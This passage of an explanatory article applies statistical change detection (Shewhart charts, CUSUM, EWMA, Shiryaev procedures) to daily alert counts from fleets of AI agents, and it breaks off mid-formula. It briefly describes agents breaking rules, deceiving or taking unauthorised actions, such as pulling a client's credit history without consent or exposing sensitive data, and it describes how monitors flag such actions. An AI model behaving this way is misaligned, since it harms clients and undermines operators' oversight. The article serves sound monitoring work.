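# Detecting shifts in the failure rate of deployed AI agents from sparse alerts

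## What does an operator learn from the alerts of a fleet of AI agents?

Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics concerned with detecting, as data arrive, that the process producing them has changed. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces it to the quality-control work of Shewhart and Page, who wanted to tell from a series of measurements when a production process had gone wrong. The paper also lists later uses, including detecting the onset of epidemics and intrusions into computer networks. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, running code or making payments. A company running thousands of agents wants to know whether they have started to break their rules more often, but its only evidence may be automated flags so rare that most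 agents go months without producing one.

### From a task to an alarm

An operator gives an agent a task, such as opening an account for a new bank client. Occasionally the agent breaks a rule, for example by pulling the client's credit history without consent. Any such violation is a failure, whether or not anyone notices it. A monitor, which is a system that inspects agents' actions, may flag what the agent did, and each flag is an alert. Some monitors are language models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes a system that OpenAI set out in October 2026, in which a model-based reviewer checks an agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for signs of deception or unauthorised action. Whatever it flags goes on to a closer investigation.

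The operator adds up each day's alerts across the whole fleet. A detector, which is a statistical rule, processes these daily totals in order and raises an alarm once there is enough evidence that the failure rate has shifted.

An alert is about one action by one agent, and whoever handles it reads a transcript and perhaps stops a run. An alarm is about the fleet and leads to a search for a cause that many agents share, such as a new model version or a changed tool. Published papers don't use the two words consistently, so it helps to check which meaning applies. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses "alarms" for flags on a single run, while *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes systems that "alert" when an average over many tasks crosses a threshold.

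The failure rate is the probability that a task contains a failure. The alert rate is the expected number of alerts per day, and its value before any shift is the baseline. The operator sees only alerts. We assume for now that the monitor catches every failure and never flags a clean task, so a 50% increase in the failure rate raises the alert rate by 50%. Real monitors make errors that limit what an operator could learn even with a perfect detector.

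### Why the operator may hold only totals

An operator might discard the record of which agent did what because full records are expensive. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients. If the bank logged every model call, reasoning step and tool use, storing and processing the logs would become impractically expensive. Even if the bank were willing to pay, the data would be spread across several companies that do not share them. Human review is also a bottleneck, because security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false.

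According to the article, cybersecurity coped by sampling, for instance by logging one network packet in a thousand. Sampling works for traffic statistics, but it would leave far too little evidence of rare failures. If a monitor looked at only one task in a thousand, a fleet with 20 alerts a day would get one alert every 50 days. Counting alerts over all tasks, and storing little else, preserves far more of the evidence per dollar.

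Software for recording what agents do involves the same trade-off. In its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic tells administrators that attaching fewer attributes to each metric generally lowers storage costs but leaves less detailed data to analyse. Claude Code's detailed traces omit prompt text and tool content unless an administrator chooses to include them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for such records, also makes recording messages opt-in and warns that they are likely to contain personal information.

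Some business customers have stricter privacy agreements, under which Anthropic does not store their inputs or outputs, with exceptions for legal duties, misuse and certain models. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so an alert can stay on file after the transcript behind it is gone. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built on a similar principle, which extracts aggregate patterns from millions of conversations so that no human reviewer has to read the raw text.

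An operator who has only a daily count is still an extreme case. Claude Code's standard attributes, for example, include user and session identifiers. The stronger reason to work from totals is statistical, and it applies even to an operator with perfect records.

### The daily total as a random number

Take a fleet of 10,000 agents, each of which does 20 tasks a day. That makes 200,000 tasks. One task in 10,000 produces an alert, so the fleet raises 20 alerts on an average day. Then one day the failure rate rises by half, to 1.5 per 10,000, and from that day on the fleet averages 30. (These round numbers make the arithmetic easy and describe no real company.)

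If each of $n$ tasks independently produces an alert with the same probability $p$, the day's total follows a binomial distribution. With many tasks and a small $p$, the binomial is very close to a simpler distribution, the Poisson, which depends only on the mean $\lambda = np$:

$$P(X = k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

Siméon Denis Poisson derived this limit in 1837, and it is also called the "law of small numbers" (*Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes*, 2013). The approximation error is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. *Bounding distributional errors via density ratios* (2019) gives a bound of $np^2$, which is 0.002 for this fleet. *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) gives a sharper bound of $np^2/\lambda$ when the mean $\lambda$ is above one, which is 0.0001 here. Replacing the binomial with the Poisson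 therefore changes no probability by more than a hundredth of a percentage point. A Poisson variable also has a variance equal to its mean, so the baseline total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5 alerts. An operator can calculate this without past data on how much the total varies.

The model rests on three conditions, and they differ a lot in how much they matter.

Independence matters most, and *Studies in Astronomical Time Series Analysis. VI* (2012) treats it as the essence of a Poisson process. The paper compares events to darts. Darts thrown at random are independent, but darts with magnets that pull them together are not, even if the throws are random. Agents that share a model, a prompt and a set of tools have many reasons to fail together. When a tool breaks, many of them may fail on the same afternoon, and the totals then vary more than they would under a Poisson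 process.

The theorem in *Fundamentals of Stein's method* also covers tasks with different alert probabilities, provided that the tasks are independent and each probability is small. If half the tasks in the example were ten times as likely to raise an alert as the other half, with the same average probability as before, the error bound would still be below 0.0002.

Whether the total is enough depends on whether the agents share a common rate. *Evidence synthesis for count distributions based on heterogeneous and incomplete aggregated data* (2013) shows this for medical trials that publish only group totals. If every patient's events follow a Poisson model with the same rate, the total count and total observation time contain all the information the data hold about that rate. Under a negative binomial model, which allows more variation between patients, the totals leave out some information,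 and one would ideally have each patient's count. Applied to agents, this means that an operator who has only totals loses no information when similar agents all shift together, but loses some when only a few of them have the problem.

The third condition is a steady workload. On a day with 300,000 tasks, the fleet would average 30 alerts even if the failure rate had not changed, the same average that the shift would produce. The operator therefore needs to know the number of tasks as well as the number of alerts to distinguish a busy week from a rise in the failure rate.

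*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* argues that most agent systems go into production only partly integrated, that defects in how the parts fit together dominate at that stage, and that monitoring averages then creates false confidence. If that is right, a new fleet may have no stable baseline to shift from, and the model describes a fleet that has already stabilized.

An operator can also track the gaps between alerts instead of daily totals. *Multivariate Time-Between-Events Monitoring* (2019) covers this approach and mentions merging many streams into one as a possible direction for research. With its streams merged, the example fleet has an alert every 72 minutes on average before the shift and every 48 minutes after it. Daily totals omit the timing of alerts within a day, but this matters little when the shift takes days to confirm.

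### One agent's record, one day's total

A single agent in this fleet averages 0.002 alerts a day, or one every 500 days. After the shift, it averages one every 333 days. Over a month, an agent has a 94% chance of no alert at the baseline rate and a 91% chance at the raised rate. Even over a full year, one agent's alerts are a poor way to tell the two rates apart, since 48% of baseline agents and 33% of shifted ones would have none.

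A single alert is weak evidence of a shift. A task is only 1.5 times as likely to produce an alert after the shift as before it, so an operator who put the chance of a shift at 1% should raise it to about 1.5%. But the fleet runs as many tasks in one day as a single agent runs in 27 years.

Pooling solves that problem and leaves a smaller one, because the total on any one day is noisy. The Poisson formula gives these chances:

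| Alerts in one day | Before the shift (mean 20) | After the shift (mean 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 56% | 4% |
| 21 to 24 | 28% | 12% |
| 25 to 29 | 14% | 32% |
| 30 or more | 2% | 52% |

Daily totals from 21 to 29 alerts occur on 42% of days before the shift and 44% of days after it. The probability of exactly 25 alerts is 4.5% before the shift and 5.1% after it, so an operator learns almost nothing from such a day. Very low or very high totals are more informative, but a rule that declares a shift at 30 or more alerts would give a false alarm on about one in 46 days before the shift and miss the shift on nearly half the days after it.

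Alert counts over several days show the shift much more clearly than a single day's count. Over ten days, the fleet produces an average of 200 alerts before the shift and 300 after it, with standard deviations of about 14 and 17, so the two ranges hardly overlap. But the operator doesn't know which ten days to add up.

### Change point, false alarm, delay

The change point is the unknown time at which the rate shifts. An alarm before then is a false alarm. The detection delay is the time from the change point to the alarm. Veeravalli and Banerjee point out that declaring a change at once gives zero delay but raises a false alarm, so the aim is the shortest average delay under a limit on false alarms.

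An operator who has a probability distribution for the change point can state that limit as a probability of false alarm. Most operators have no such distribution, so they usually use the mean time to false alarm, which is the average time a detector runs with no shift before it raises an alarm. For the rule that fires at 30 alerts, the mean time to false alarm is 46 days, and the alarm comes on average on the second day after a shift. Raising the threshold to 35 increases the mean time to false alarm to about 670 days and the average wait after a shift to about five days.

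Both versions of this rule use only one day's data at a time. Veeravalli and Banerjee give a simulated example of how much earlier data can help. They generate random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and raise the mean from 0 to 0.1 at step 500. The change is not visible on a plot of the data, but a statistic that accumulates evidence across steps stays near zero before the change and crosses its threshold around step 1,000. CUSUM, the cumulative-sum detector that goes back to Page, also accumulates evidence.

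### Judging one run, and testing before release

Much of the writing on agent monitoring is about catching individual failures as they happen, rather than detecting changes in the failure rate. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and halts the run or hands it to a person. In the chain above, this is the monitor's job, and it has to be done before the agent sends the money or deletes the records. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. The fleet's total number of alerts would not have helped there, because one more alert among 20 does not stand out.

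Detection within a single run and across a fleet can use the same mathematics. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* applies CUSUM inside a single run, adding up how surprising the agent's behaviour is compared with healthy runs. A flagged run may still be repairable. The same paper cites AgentTether, which repaired 59% of the failed banking tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark for tool-using agents. A fleet alarm doesn't repair any run, but it can reveal a deterioration that reviewers miss when they handle alerts one at a time, even if they handle each one correctly.

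Testing before release estimates a failure rate, but under conditions the tester sets. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluations of both models and safeguards at each stage from research to public deployment, with a safety review before a model moves on. Conditions keep changing after the last review. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds three kinds of drift that recur in the literature: in an agent's memory and retrieved context, in the versions of its tools, and in its environment or workload. A test of 10,000 tasks is also too small to distinguish the example's two rates reliably. At the baseline rate it would average one failure and find none 37% of the time, and at the raised rate it would average 1.5 failures and find none 22% of the time.

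Unlike a test, a detector also runs indefinitely. A 2% risk of a wrong result may be acceptable for a single test, but the rule that fires at 30 alerts runs that risk every day. Over a year without any shift, it will almost certainly raise a false alarm.

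## How does a detector turn daily alert counts into an alarm?

The simplest detector, called a Shewhart chart, compares each day's alert count with a fixed limit and ignores all earlier days. The rule that raises an alarm at 30 alerts is one example. By convention, the limit is three standard deviations above the baseline. For the example fleet that is $20 + 3\sqrt{20}$, or about 33.4, so the chart raises an alarm on any day with 34 or more alerts. Before a shift, this happens about once in 370 days. It would happen about once in 740 days if the counts were normally distributed, but high counts are more common under a Poisson distribution. After the shift to 30 alerts a day, each day has a 26% chance of crossing the limit, so the alarm comes on about the fourth day on average.

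*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes the chart's weakness as "information loss". The chart tests each day's count separately, so it can't use evidence that builds up over several days. Suppose the first four days after the shift bring 29, 33, 27 and 31 alerts. None of these counts crosses the limit, but they total 120 where the baseline predicts 80, with a standard deviation of about 9. The total is therefore about four and a half standard deviations above the baseline.

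Earlier days' counts matter less when the shift is large. If the rate tripled to 60 alerts a day, the first day's count would cross the limit more than 99.9% of the time. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that, for a given rate of false alarms, no other rule is more likely than a limit on each day's count to catch a shift on the day it occurs.

### From a likelihood ratio to CUSUM

CUSUM adds up evidence from day to day. It measures the evidence in one day's count by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that count after the shift divided by its probability before. For Poisson counts with mean $\lambda_0$ before the shift and $\lambda_1$ after it, the factorials cancel and leave

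$$\frac{P_1(X = x)}{P_0(X = x)} = \left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0}\right)^{x} e^{-(\lambda_1 - \lambda_0)}$$

In the example, a count of 29 is 5.8 times as probable after the shift as before it, and a count of 21 is only 0.23 times as probable. If the days are independent, the ratio for several days is the product of the daily ratios. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which day $t$ contributes

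$$\ell_t = X_t \ln\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0} - (\lambda_1 - \lambda_0)$$

For this fleet, $\ell_t$ is about $0.405\,X_t - 10$.

If the operator knew that a shift could only have begun on day $k$, it would be enough to add up $\ell$ from day $k$ onwards. Since $k$ is unknown, CUSUM considers every possible starting day and keeps the largest sum. It also allows for the possibility that no shift has happened yet, which has a sum of zero, so the result never falls below zero:

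$$S_t = \max\left(0,\ \max_{1 \le k \le t}\ \sum_{i=k}^{t} \ell_i\right)$$

Nobody has to repeat that search every day. The best sum ending today either extends yesterday's best sum or starts from nothing, which gives the form that people use in practice:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\ S_{t-1} + X_t \ln\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0} - (\lambda_1 - \lambda_0)\right), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

The detector raises an alarm on the first day that $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. It needs to store only one number. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the change point is the day after $S_t$ was last zero before the alarm, so investigators know which model release or tool update to look at first.

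A day's evidence is zero at the break-even count, $(\lambda_1 - \lambda_0)/\ln(\lambda_1/\lambda_0)$, which is about 24.7 alerts here. Higher counts raise $S$, and lower counts reduce it unless it is already at zero. At an average of 20 alerts a day, the average daily evidence is −1.89, so $S$ keeps returning to zero. After a shift to an average of 30, it is +2.16, so $S$ climbs. The average daily gain after the shift, here 2.16, is the information per day.

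The operator has to choose both rates in advance. *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) describes the usual practice of estimating the baseline from historical data in "Phase I" and monitoring new data in "Phase II". The operator sets the raised rate $\lambda_1$ by deciding the smallest increase worth detecting. The paper also warns that most research covers only changes in the mean, with counts that remain Poisson, and that the charts' performance is unclear when a change also alters the shape of the distribution.

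This CUSUM detects only increases. *Multichart Schemes for Detecting Changes in Disease Incidence* notes that health surveillance also normally looks for increases, because they cause trouble for public health workers. A fall in alerts could also matter to an operator, for instance if a monitor has stopped working. Detecting a fall requires a second sum that grows when counts are low.

### Seven days of counts

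With a threshold of $h = 6.9$, close to the natural logarithm of 1,000, the detector raises an alarm when the counts since any one starting day are about 1,000 times as probable with a shift as without one. In this made-up week, the shift happens at the start of day 4.

| Day | Alerts | Evidence from that day | $S$ at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | −1.49 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | −2.70 | 0 |
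| 3 | 24 | −0.27 | 0 |
| 4 | 29 | +1.76 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 33 | +3.38 | 5.14 |
| 6 | 27 | +0.95 | 6.09 |
| 7 | 31 | +2.57 | 8.66 |

CUSUM signals an alarm on day 7, the fourth day of the raised rate, although no count reached the Shewhart limit. The 27 alerts on day 6 are unremarkable on their own, since the baseline produces that many or more on about one day in 13, but CUSUM adds them to the evidence from days 4 and 5.

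Resetting the sum to zero keeps earlier good days from hiding a recent change. Without the reset, the sum would have reached only 4.2 by day 7, because it would still include the −4.5 from the first three days. The problem gets worse the longer a fleet runs well. After a year at the baseline, the sum without resets would average about −690, and if it then rose by 2.16 a day, it would take about 319 days to get back to zero.

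Raising the threshold $h$ makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. Xie and colleagues run CUSUM on simulated data much like Veeravalli and Banerjee's, with a small rise in the mean at step 500. A threshold of 2 gives an alarm 60 steps after the change, while a threshold of 1 gives a false alarm at step 112. This is a single run, and the 60-step delay was lucky, since the statistic gains only 0.005 per step on average after the change. The delay theory covers how to choose $h$ for a given mean time to false alarm.

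Dividing the running sum and its threshold by $\ln(\lambda_1/\lambda_0)$ converts both to alerts. Each day the detector adds that day's count minus 24.7 to the sum, and it raises an alarm when the sum reaches about 17 alerts. *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* uses this form, which it credits to Lucas, and calls the break-even count (here 24.7) the reference value. It also relates CUSUM to Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which adds up the same log-likelihood ratios to choose between two fixed hypotheses. CUSUM is in effect a series of these tests, with a new one starting each time the sum returns to zero.

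Health agencies have used the method on counts similar to an operator's. *Validity and timeliness of syndromic influenza surveillance during the autumn/winter wave* applied a Poisson CUSUM to the daily number of patients with respiratory symptoms in emergency data from late 2009. It rounded reference values of at least one to whole numbers. With a reference value of 25, the running excess in the example would be 4, 12, 14 and 20 alerts on days 4 to 7, so the alarm would still come on day 7. The study also started the sum above zero so that it would signal sooner. An operator might do the same after repairing a fault, because if the repair failed, the shift would be present from the first day.

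### Busy days, risky tasks and single tasks

The example has so far assumed 200,000 tasks every day. If the number of tasks $n_t$ varies, the operator can replace the fixed daily rates with $n_t p_0$ and $n_t p_1$, where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities of an alert per task before and after the shift. The day's evidence becomes

$$\ell_t = X_t \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} - n_t(p_1 - p_0)$$

On a day with 300,000 tasks, the break-even count rises from 24.7 to 37. Thirty alerts that day contribute −2.8, whereas the fixed-rate formula would wrongly add 2.2.

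An operator who records the outcome of every task doesn't have to wait for the day to end. The Bernoulli CUSUM uses the same recursion but updates after each task, with one of two weights:

$$W = \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} \ \text{ with an alert}, \qquad W = \ln\frac{1 - p_1}{1 - p_0} \ \text{ without one}$$

For the example fleet, an alert adds 0.405 and a task without one subtracts 0.00005, so about 8,100 tasks without an alert cancel one alert. Over a full day, the tasks without alerts subtract 10, the same amount ($\lambda_1 - \lambda_0$) that the daily version subtracts. Updating after each task can raise the alarm some hours earlier. It also gives $S$ more opportunities to cross the threshold by chance, so $h$ must be slightly higher to keep the same mean time to false alarm.

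The gain is much larger where events come slowly. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, warn that combining a surgeon's results over time before assessing them can delay detecting a decline. They recommend a Bernoulli CUSUM that updates after each case and adjusts for the patient's risk. In their simulations, it detected changes in the adverse event rate better than the variable life adjusted display, a popular chart of the running difference between expected and observed outcomes.

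The risk adjustment could help an operator too, since moving money is riskier for an agent than summarising a document. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the weights for a patient with baseline risk $p_t$ and a shift that multiplies the odds of an adverse event by $R$:

$$W = \ln\frac{R}{1 - p_t + R p_t} \ \text{ with an event}, \qquad W = \ln\frac{1}{1 - p_t + R p_t} \ \text{ without one}$$

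Suppose $R$ is 1.5, and compare a task with a 1% chance of an alert to one with a 0.01% chance. An alert adds about 0.40 in either case, but a clean result subtracts 0.005 on the riskier task, 100 times as much as on the safer one. If the fleet takes on more risky work, these larger subtractions offset the extra alerts, so the sum doesn't rise as it would after a shift, provided that the estimated risks are right.

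Running a separate CUSUM for each agent would not solve the shortage of data. Butt (2026), in *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud*, tried the equivalent on Bitcoin-OTC, a network in which traders rate one another, with simulated fraudsters added. Half the traders have two ratings or fewer. Butt assumes that 90% of an honest trader's ratings are positive and that this falls to 70% after a shift, so each rating that is not positive adds 1.10 to the sum. Two such ratings add only 2.20, so a trader with two ratings can't reach the alarm threshold of 3. Butt also calculates that, for one type of attack and with two ratings per trader, no method that looks at each trader separately could exceed an F1 score of 0.451, where 1 would mean catching every fraudster with no false accusations.

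### A moving average instead of a sum

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, also uses past days but gives them less and less weight:

$$Z_t = w X_t + (1 - w) Z_{t-1}$$

With $w = 0.2$, today's count has a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16% and the day before's 12.8%. With $w = 1$, the formula uses only today's count and becomes a Shewhart chart. Starting from 20, the average of the example's counts is 20.6 on day 3, then 22.3, 24.4, 24.9 and 26.2 on days 4 to 7. At the baseline, the standard deviation of this average settles at about 1.5 alerts, so a limit three standard deviations above 20 is about 24.5. The average first exceeds that limit on day 6, which triggers the alarm.

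That is a day earlier than CUSUM, but the comparison isn't fair because the two limits weren't set to give the same mean time to false alarm. The EWMA can also be slower to detect a shift after a run of quiet days, because the average has fallen below the baseline and has further to climb, whereas CUSUM can't fall below zero.

Xie and colleagues note that an EWMA needs no prior knowledge of the distributions before and after a change. The operator doesn't have to specify $\lambda_1$, but still needs to know how much the average varies at the baseline to set a sensible limit. Making fewer assumptions can be an advantage. Butt reports that on the Bitcoin ratings, 56% of which have the same value, a simple moving average beat a CUSUM designed for normally distributed data in several types of attack. When Butt reduced each rating to positive or not, so that a Bernoulli CUSUM fitted the data,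 combining that CUSUM with the moving average worked better than the moving average alone.

### The probability that a shift has happened

Unlike CUSUM, which makes no assumption about when a shift is likely, Albert Shiryaev's procedure starts from a probability distribution for the change point. Each day, it computes the probability that the shift has already happened. The standard version uses a geometric distribution, which means that if the shift hasn't happened yet, it has the same chance $\rho$ of happening each day.

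The calculation has two steps. If yesterday's probability was $p_{t-1}$, the operator first allows for a shift occurring today:

$$\tilde{p}_t = p_{t-1} + (1 - p_{t-1})\rho$$

Bayes' rule then brings in today's count through its likelihood ratio, $L_t = e^{\ell_t}$:

$$p_t = \frac{\tilde{p}_t L_t}{\tilde{p}_t L_t + (1 - \tilde{p}_t)}$$

The detector raises an alarm when $p_t$ reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 99%, the probability that an alarm is false is at most 1% if the assumed distribution is right. Shiryaev proved that a threshold rule like this has the shortest average delay for its probability of false alarm.

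The table shows the calculation for the same seven days, using daily shift probabilities of 1% and 0.1%. The last column gives the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, a related measure that does not require a value of $\rho$.

| Day | Alerts | Probability of a shift, $\rho$ = 1% | Probability of a shift, $\rho$ = 0.1% | Shiryaev–Roberts statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1 |
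| 3 | 24 | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 29 | 10% | 1% | 11 |
| 5 | 33 | 78% | 25% | 341 |
| 6 | 27 | 90% | 47% | 882 |
| 7 | 31 | 99.2% | 92% | 11,531 |

An operator who expects a shift about every 100 days becomes more than 99% sure on day 7 that one has happened. Given the same counts, an operator who expects a shift about every 1,000 days is only 92% sure and needs more data. The prior can also influence the alarm too much. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe the extreme case of a rule based only on the prior. With a 1% daily chance of a shift, an operator who never looked at an alert would, after 459 days, be 99% sure that one had happened.

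Under the geometric distribution, a shift that hasn't happened yet is equally likely to happen on any given day. In practice, a fleet's problems tend to follow new model versions and tool updates, but the two-step calculation also works if $\rho$ changes from day to day. Suppose the operator gives a release on day 4 a 20% chance of causing the shift. The 29 alerts that day then raise the probability that the shift has happened to 60%, rather than the 10% found with a constant $\rho$. However, a confident guess about a release could let a few counts that are high by chance trigger a false alarm.

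Operators with no basis for choosing $\rho$ can use the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, which comes from dividing the odds of a shift by $\rho$ and letting $\rho$ go to zero. It has its own recursion:

$$R_t = (1 + R_{t-1})\,L_t, \qquad R_0 = 0$$

$R_t$ adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting days with equal weight, while CUSUM keeps only the largest. With a threshold of 1,000, the example's alarm again comes on day 7. $R_t$ is 11,531 that day, with half coming from a shift starting on day 4 and 38% from one starting on day 3. CUSUM correctly picks day 4, but the counts leave real doubt about the date. With counts like these, an investigation that looked only at day 4's changes could easily miss the cause.

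### When alerts arrive in continuous time

Monitors raise alerts at particular moments, and an operator could update the evidence at any time rather than at the end of each day. Mathematicians call this the Poisson disorder problem, in which a Poisson process changes its rate at an unknown moment and the task is to raise an alarm as close to that moment as possible. Bayraktar, Dayanik and Karatzas (2006), in *Adaptive Poisson disorder problem*, give the likelihood ratio for a change at time zero, after $t$ days and $N_t$ alerts:

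$$L_t = \left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0}\right)^{N_t} e^{-(\lambda_1 - \lambda_0)t}$$

This is the daily formula applied in continuous time. In the example, each alert multiplies the ratio by 1.5, and each hour that passes multiplies it by 0.66. If there is an even chance at noon that the rate has shifted, and no alert arrives by three o'clock, the probability falls to about 22%. An alert at three o'clock then raises it to 30%. An alert every 58 minutes would keep the ratio level, which is equivalent to the break-even count of 24.7 a day.

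A detector can also account for how serious each alert is. *Quickest detection of a minimum of disorder times* considers processes in which each event has a "mark", such as a size. If the distribution of marks changes along with the rate, each event multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two rates and by the ratio of that mark's probabilities after and before the change. If severe cases made up twice as large a share of alerts after the shift, a severe alert in the example would triple the odds, since $1.5 \times 2 = 3$.

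The usual assumption about the change point is an exponential distribution, which is the continuous version of the geometric, along with some probability that the change has happened before monitoring begins. If $\rho$ is now the rate of shifts per day, the probability $p$ of a shift changes between alerts at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = (1 - p)\left(\rho - (\lambda_1 - \lambda_0)\,p\right)$$

As time passes, a shift is more likely to have occurred, but the absence of alerts is evidence against one. *The disorder problem for compound Poisson processes with exponential jumps* (Gapeev, 2005) shows that the probability that a shift has occurred therefore falls between alerts only when it is above $\rho/(\lambda_1 - \lambda_0)$, and rises when it is below that level. With $\rho = 0.01$ the level is 0.1%, so a period without alerts lowers any probability high enough to worry an operator.

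To decide when to raise the alarm, the standard problem puts a price on both kinds of error. The best alarm time $\tau$ for a change at time $\theta$ minimizes

$$P(\tau < \theta) + c\,E[(\tau - \theta)^+]$$

where $c$ is the cost of one day's delay relative to a false alarm, and $(\tau - \theta)^+$ is the delay, or zero if the alarm comes too early. The solution is again to raise an alarm when the probability reaches a threshold. Gapeev proves that the threshold is never below $\rho/(\rho + c)$. The reason is that waiting a moment longer costs $cp$ if the shift has already happened, but gains $\rho(1 - p)$ from the chance that it is about to happen, which would turn a false alarm into a correct one. Below $\rho/(\rho + c)$, waiting costs less than it gains.

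If a false alarm is as bad as ten days of delay, $c$ is 0.1, and the operator should never raise an alarm while the probability is under 9%. The best threshold is usually higher, because waiting also brings more evidence. When delay is weighted so heavily that $c + \rho$ is at least $\lambda_1 - \lambda_0$, the formula gives the exact threshold. In the example, one day of delay would have to be about as bad as ten false alarms, and the operator should then raise the alarm at a probability of 0.1%.

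Finding the threshold in all other cases took three decades. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Point Processes* (Brandenberger, Mossel and Sridhar, 2025) credits Gal'chuk and Rozovskii, and then Davis, with the first studies of the problem in the 1970s, and *Solving the Poisson Disorder Problem* (Peskir and Shiryaev, 2002) with the full solution for known rates. Bayraktar and colleagues extended the theory to cases where the raised rate is unknown.

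Continuous monitoring needs a more detailed baseline model than daily totals do. If most agents work during office hours and the detector uses a constant baseline rate, the evidence for a shift will build up every afternoon and disappear every night. An operator can correct for this by using a different pair of rates for each hour, or by counting tasks instead of hours, as the Bernoulli CUSUM does. Daily totals avoid the problem because each covers a full daily cycle, although weekends still need their own rates.

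## How fast can a shift be detected at a given rate of false alarms?

Lowering a detector's threshold shortens its delay but causes more false alarms, so the delay means little without the rate of false alarms. At any given rate, there is a minimum delay, and CUSUM achieves it. For the example fleet, if the operator accepts a false alarm about every 1,000 days, a 50% rise takes about three days to detect.

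### Four ways to measure false alarms and delay

If $\tau$ is the day of the alarm and $E_\infty$ is the average when no shift ever happens, the mean time to false alarm is

$$\gamma = E_\infty[\tau]$$

A detector that averages 1,000 days before a false alarm can still raise one much sooner. A fixed limit on daily counts has the same chance of a false alarm every day, so with $\gamma = 1{,}000$ it has a 31% chance of raising one in the first year. CUSUM behaves in nearly the same way.

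The unit of time also matters. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies change detection to the tokens, or word fragments, of a language model's answer to find where the model starts making things up. A mean time to false alarm of 100 tokens means a 1% chance of a false alarm per token, but about 70% of sound answers would trigger one because an answer has about 120 tokens. Reducing that share to 1% requires a mean time of about 10,000 tokens.

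An operator who has a probability distribution for the change point $\Gamma$ can instead limit $P(\tau < \Gamma)$, the chance of a false alarm before the shift, but this chance depends heavily on how often shifts happen. For a detector with $\gamma = 1{,}000$ days, it is about 9% if shifts come every 100 days on average and 91% if they come every 10,000 days.

Without such a distribution, the operator needs a measure of delay that holds for any change point. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) explains that no detector has the shortest average delay for every change point at once, so theorists minimize the worst case. Gary Lorden proposed one version in 1971. If the shift comes at the start of day $n$ and the alarm at the end of day $\tau$, his worst-case delay is

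$$J_L(\tau) = \sup_{n \ge 1}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ E_n\left[(\tau - n + 1)^+ \mid X_1, \dots, X_{n-1}\right]$$

Here $E_n$ is the average when the shift comes on day $n$. The formula takes the worst change point and also the worst possible counts before it (the "ess sup" ignores histories with zero probability). Moshe Pollak's 1985 version keeps the worst change point but averages over the earlier counts, given that no alarm has come yet:

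$$J_P(\tau) = \sup_{n \ge 1}\ E_n\left[\tau - n + 1 \mid \tau \ge n\right]$$

The two measures can differ a lot for a moving average. The EWMA in the example has a limit of 24.5. If the average is at 20 when the shift comes and every later day brings exactly 30 alerts, it crosses the limit on the third day. If it starts near zero, after a long run of days with no alerts, it takes eight days. Such a run is almost impossible at 20 alerts a day, but Lorden's measure still counts it, so critics call the measure too pessimistic.

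The two measures of delay agree for CUSUM. Its sum never falls below zero, so the worst moment for a shift is when the sum is at zero, whatever the earlier counts were. Veeravalli and Banerjee point out that both delays are therefore easy to simulate by starting the detector at zero and putting the shift on the first day.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Lorden proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal for his measure, meaning that the ratio of its worst-case delay to the shortest possible one approaches 1 as $\gamma$ grows. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM has exactly the shortest worst-case delay for any $\gamma \ge 1$, according to *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022).

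Both theorems assume that the counts are independent, that they follow one known distribution before the shift and another after it, and that the shift is permanent. For the example fleet, the operator would have to know that the rate is 20 before the shift and 30 after it. If the rate rises to 24 instead, a CUSUM designed for 30 still works, but the theorems no longer guarantee that it is the best choice.

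The results also extend to alerts in continuous time. *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* (2016) derives a lower bound on Lorden's delay for a family that includes Poisson processes and shows that CUSUM attains it.

Pollak's measure is harder to optimize exactly, and the 2011 review still listed this as an open problem. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal for it too, and that the Shiryaev–Roberts detector comes within a constant of the shortest delay. Shiryaev–Roberts is also exactly optimal for the average delay when the shift comes after a very long time, which may suit a fleet that runs for years. The differences between these detectors are small compared with the effect of the data.

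### The delay law

The main result is a simple formula. When $\gamma$ is large, the shortest possible delay is about

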